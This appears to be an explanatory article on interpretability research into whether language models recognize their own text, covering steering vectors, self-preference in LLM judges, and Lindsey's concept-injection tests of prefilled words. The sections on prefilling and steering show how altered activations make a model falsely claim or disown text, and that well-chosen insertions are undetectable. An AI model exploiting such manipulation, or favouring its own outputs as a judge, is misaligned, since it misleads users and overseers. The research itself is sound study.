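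## What a model's internal activity shows about claims of authorship

A model's answers alone rarely show whether it claimed to have written a text because the wording was familiar, because it recognized the style or because it had a self-model. Researchers who have the model's weights can record its internal activity while it reads, then change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Activations and steering

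A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations, which the next layer updates. Llama3-8b-Instruct has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat the list as a vector, or a point in space, where moving in a certain direction can correspond to a change in meaning.

To find the direction for some property, researchers record activations on texts that have the property and on texts that lack it, and subtract the averages:

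v = average with the property − average without it

Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards the property and a negative α pushes it away. Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), adding 2v gives (5, 4), and removing the direction gives (0, 4).

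### A vector for claims of authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for such a direction in Llama3-8b-Instruct, which could tell its own texts from human ones but not reliably from those of other chat models. They started with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had judged confidently and correctly. They then asked the model again who wrote each text, offering answers such as "Me" and "Someone else" under the letters A and B. The model answered correctly about 68% of the time. It identified both texts correctly in 290 pairs, and the researchers used the average difference in activations between the two texts in these pairs as their vector.

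A vector made this way might represent only the letter A or the word "me". So the researchers recorded activations while the model followed simple instructions to output "A", "yes", "I" or "someone", and removed the corresponding directions from the vector. A tool that estimates which words a vector makes more likely still linked one end of the vector to "my", "I" and "match", and the other end to "their", "different" and "other".

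Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16, at moderate strength, made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them, regardless of who had written them. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally suggested a journalist, but with the vector added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

Two tests suggest that the vector did not simply make the model say "yes" to anything. Adding it at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, although subtracting it at high strength had a modest effect. When a prompt stated that someone else had written a text and asked the model to agree, the steered model disagreed. In other informal trials, however, the vector affected more than authorship. With the vector added, the model said it was a robot called Optimus Prime. With the vector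 subtracted, it gave the abbreviation for Maine as "Mn" instead of "Me". At very high strength, the model produced nonsense full of the word "good".

The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and supportive, and those that activated it least were hostile or technical. Many chat models write cheerfully and supportively, so the vector may represent the writing of AI assistants in general. People wrote all the contrasting texts, so the procedure would not have separated Llama 3's style from another assistant's.

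### Changing the text instead of the answer

In another experiment, which Ackerman and Panickssery call "coloring", they added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the token that produces the answer. The model became more likely to claim a text when they added the vector and less likely when they subtracted it. The method also worked with pairs of texts, where the model could answer only "1" or "2". A simple push towards saying "me" can't explain the result with pairs, because neither answer means "me".

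The researchers describe this as changing the model's perception of the text. But a model processes later tokens using the activations of earlier ones, so the vector may have labeled the text as the model's own without changing how the model processed the text's style.

They also tested whether the unsteered model uses this direction. Removing it at the answer token reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, again regardless of the true author, and did not affect the unrelated tasks.

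### The base model and the chat model

The base version of Llama 3 couldn't recognize its own writing when shown one text at a time. Yet in both the base and chat versions, the model's own texts activated the vector more than human texts did, even when the prompt contained no question. This difference was strongest at layers 4 to 6. The vector's activation at the answer token correlated with claims of authorship only in the chat version, where the correlation rose steeply between layers 14 and 16. The correlation did not appear when the researchers left out the tags that mark who is speaking.

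Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that both the base and chat models detect features of the text, but only the chat model uses them to judge whether it wrote the text, because post-training gave it experience of its own output. The chat model doesn't seem to rely on perplexity for this judgment, since perplexity didn't correlate with its answers about single texts any more than it had with its answers about pairs. A simpler explanation for the base model's failure is that it never learned that "you" in a question refers to itself, so it could have the relevant information but be unable to connect it to the question.

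Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar difference without asking the models anything. The chat models they tested were less uncertain while reading their own answers than while reading other models' answers, but the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was not. They also followed an open model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The effect was essentially absent in the base model. After fine-tuning on example answers, it appeared only when the text carried the assistant label. After further training on preferred and rejected answers, it also appeared without the label.

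### Why control of a claim is not accuracy

A vector can determine whether a model claims a text without helping it to claim the right ones. Suppose a model has some evidence e about each text, which averages +1 for its own texts and −1 for other texts, with a standard deviation of 1. It claims a text when

e + α > 0

where α is the amount of steering. Without steering, it claims 84% of its own texts and 16% of the others, so it is 84% accurate. If researchers set α to 3, it claims practically all of its own texts and 98% of the others, and its accuracy falls to 51%. The steering now controls the claims almost completely, but the model's accuracy came from e.

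G. reports nearly this pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. He steered the model along a direction related to its uncertainty about upcoming tokens and tested it on 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. The table shows the average probability that the model claimed to have written a summary.

| Steering at all tokens | Its own summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.16 |
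| Strongly towards low uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Strongly towards high uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Much of the effect came from tokens outside the summary. When G. steered only the text before the summary, the model's probability of claiming human summaries as its own rose from 0.16 to as much as 0.71. When he steered only the summary's tokens, strong steering in either direction made the model deny its own summaries, and steering never made it claim human ones. Changing the context can therefore change whether the model claims a summary, even when the summary stays the same.

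Researchers can test whether a direction helps make a model's claims of authorship accurate by removing it from the model's activations on a text and checking whether the model gets worse at telling its own texts from others. Ackerman and Panickssery did this with their vector. If the direction had carried no useful information, the model's confidence in the correct answer should have fallen in about half of the trials. It fell in 56% to 58% of trials with single texts and in 53% to 56% with pairs. The direction seems to contribute something, but the model must rely mostly on other information. Consistent with this, the vector's natural activation on the continuations correlated only weakly with the model's confidence that it was the author. The correlation was about 0.11 for the model's own texts, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation.

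A model's activations can also contain far more information than its answers show. When Ardoin and colleagues withheld the original article, perplexity was, even at its best, little better than chance at telling a model's news summaries from human ones. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations ranked the model's own summary above a human one at least 98.6% of the time. The classifier was external to the model and learned from labeled examples, so the result doesn't show whether the model would use the difference if asked.

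G. also found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could name famous human authors from short passages, and that it seemed to reach those answers at the same layers and token positions as its answers about its own authorship. If the two abilities share a mechanism, the model may recognize its own text the way it recognizes any other familiar author's. He considers this evidence preliminary and could not identify the mechanism.

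### Steering judges away from their own answers

Researchers have used the same technique on judges that favour their own work. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct choose between its own summaries of 1,000 BBC articles and GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the same pairs, and their majority vote served as the standard. This sorted the judge's choices into three groups that matter here:

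- *Unjustified self-preference*: the judge picked its own summary, but the outside judges preferred GPT-3.5's.
- *Justified self-preference*: the judge and the outside judges both preferred the judge's summary.
- *Agreement on the rival*: both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

The researchers showed each pair in both orders and discarded any where the order changed the judge's choice. They made one kind of vector by subtracting average activations, and another by adjusting a vector step by step until it changed the judge's answer. They built each kind twice, once from prompts that labelled the judge's own summary and once from prompts that didn't. For comparison, they tried a form of fine-tuning and a prompt with a reminder about bias.

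| Method | Unjustified self-preference reversed | Justified self-preference reversed | Agreement on the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, unlabelled | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Adjusted vector, labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Adjusted vector, unlabelled | 97% | 47% | 50% |

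Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, but the averaged vectors reversed nearly as many of the justified ones. A judge that always picked its rival's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0% in the three columns, so the averaged vectors mostly made the judge reject its own summaries, good or bad. The reminder's results may contain an error, because it is hard to see why a warning about bias would change every justified choice and no unjustified one.

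The net effect depends on how many of the judge's choices were right to begin with. Suppose it picks its own summary 100 times and is right 60 times. The unlabelled averaged vector would correct about 39 of the 40 wrong choices but reverse 52 of the 60 right ones, leaving 47 right. Fine-tuning would correct only about 20 of the wrong choices but reverse about 7 of the right ones, leaving 73 right.

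Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that unjustified self-preference may lie along one direction while justified self-preference involves others. The result also fits a single direction that represents picking or rejecting one's own summary but not whether the choice is justified. They measured only which summary the judge preferred, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors worked by weakening recognition. Researchers could check this by asking the steered judge who wrote each summary.

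### Asking a model whether it meant a word

The experiments so far concern finished texts. A model can also face the question of authorship in the middle of a conversation, because software often lets a user write part of the assistant's reply, a practice known as prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested how Claude models distinguish such insertions from their own words:

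1. Claude read a sentence and a request to say what word came to mind.
2. Lindsey filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. He asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude typically called it an accident.
4. He repeated the conversation, but this time added a vector for "bread" to Claude's activations on the sentence, before the reply.

To make the vector, Lindsey recorded the activations that followed the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. When he added the vector to Claude's earlier activations, Claude more often said it had meant to write the word, and made up a reason for thinking of bread. The visible conversation was the same with and without the vector, so the difference in Claude's answers must have come from the earlier activations.

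Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he planted the concept of a different word to check that the effect didn't come from just any disturbance. Planting the right concept after the reply, while Claude read the follow-up question, did not reduce its disavowals in the same way. He also checked that Claude could still copy the sentence correctly, in case the vector had made it misread the text.

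The paper reports the method's success rate only in charts. In Claude Opus 4.1, the effect was confined to a range of layers slightly past the middle of the model. Disavowals dropped most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and dropped less in many of the other Claude models, which dated back to the Claude 3 generation. These are each model's best results across many layers and injection strengths, and selecting the best results tends to overstate the effect. The scoring was also generous, because an answer didn't count as a disavowal if Claude first said it had meant the word and then took that back. The often-repeated success rate of about 20% comes from another experiment in the paper, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a planted concept.

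One explanation is that Claude compares the word in its reply with what it had been about to say. Another is that the vector made the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" looked like a sensible answer to the request. The copying test doesn't fully rule out the second explanation because, as the paper suggests, Claude may use different layers to copy a sentence and to interpret it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tried a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They made an open request, such as asking it to think of a food, and inserted the start of an answer about haggis. They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. In the five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the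 stored results for the open request with those for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The researchers could also do the reverse and lead the model to report a prefill that had never happened, by swapping in the stored results for haggis when it had chosen its own food. This worked for at least one timing of the swap in all eight subjects they tried. The swap could come as late as the point where the model began to assess its answer, so the model apparently makes the comparison when it needs to report. The part of the change along the directions for surprise and uncertainty had no effect and the rest reproduced the whole effect, so surprise at the inserted words doesn't explain these reports.

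The stored results contain the user's request as well as any plan for answering it. After the swap, the model may have treated the request as "describe haggis", which an answer about haggis would fit. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on a comparison with earlier activity, but it doesn't fully separate the intended answer from the request.

### Recognizing a style and checking an earlier state

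A model that recognizes an old text by its style uses evidence in the text, which an external classifier or another model could use too. Checking a reply against the model's own earlier activity relies instead on activations that a person reading the conversation can't see. Most recognition tests show the text in a new conversation, so they can measure only recognition by style.

A model may still rely on style within a conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a style mismatch was the main influence on whether models flagged inserted text as foreign.

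Checking an earlier state is closer to self-knowledge than recognizing one's own style is, for two reasons. First, the model's report depends on the thing it describes. Lindsey calls this "grounding" and tested it directly by planting concepts in the model. When he changed what the model had been representing, its account of what it had meant changed too. The new account was false, since Claude had not chosen the word, but the change shows that the answer was not based only on the visible text. Second, the check gives the model an advantage over an outside reader, which knowing its own style doesn't necessarily do.

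Even this check can't establish who produced a word. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, unless someone alters the activations directly. Suppose Claude gives "bread" a probability of 20%. The software may draw that word at random, or a user may type it into the reply. The activations before and after the word are identical in the two cases, so Claude has no internal record of which happened. The check can detect a word that doesn't fit what Claude was about to say, but it can't distinguish a well-chosen insertion from Claude's own output. Another copy of the same model, given the whole conversation, would compute the same activations and could make the same check.
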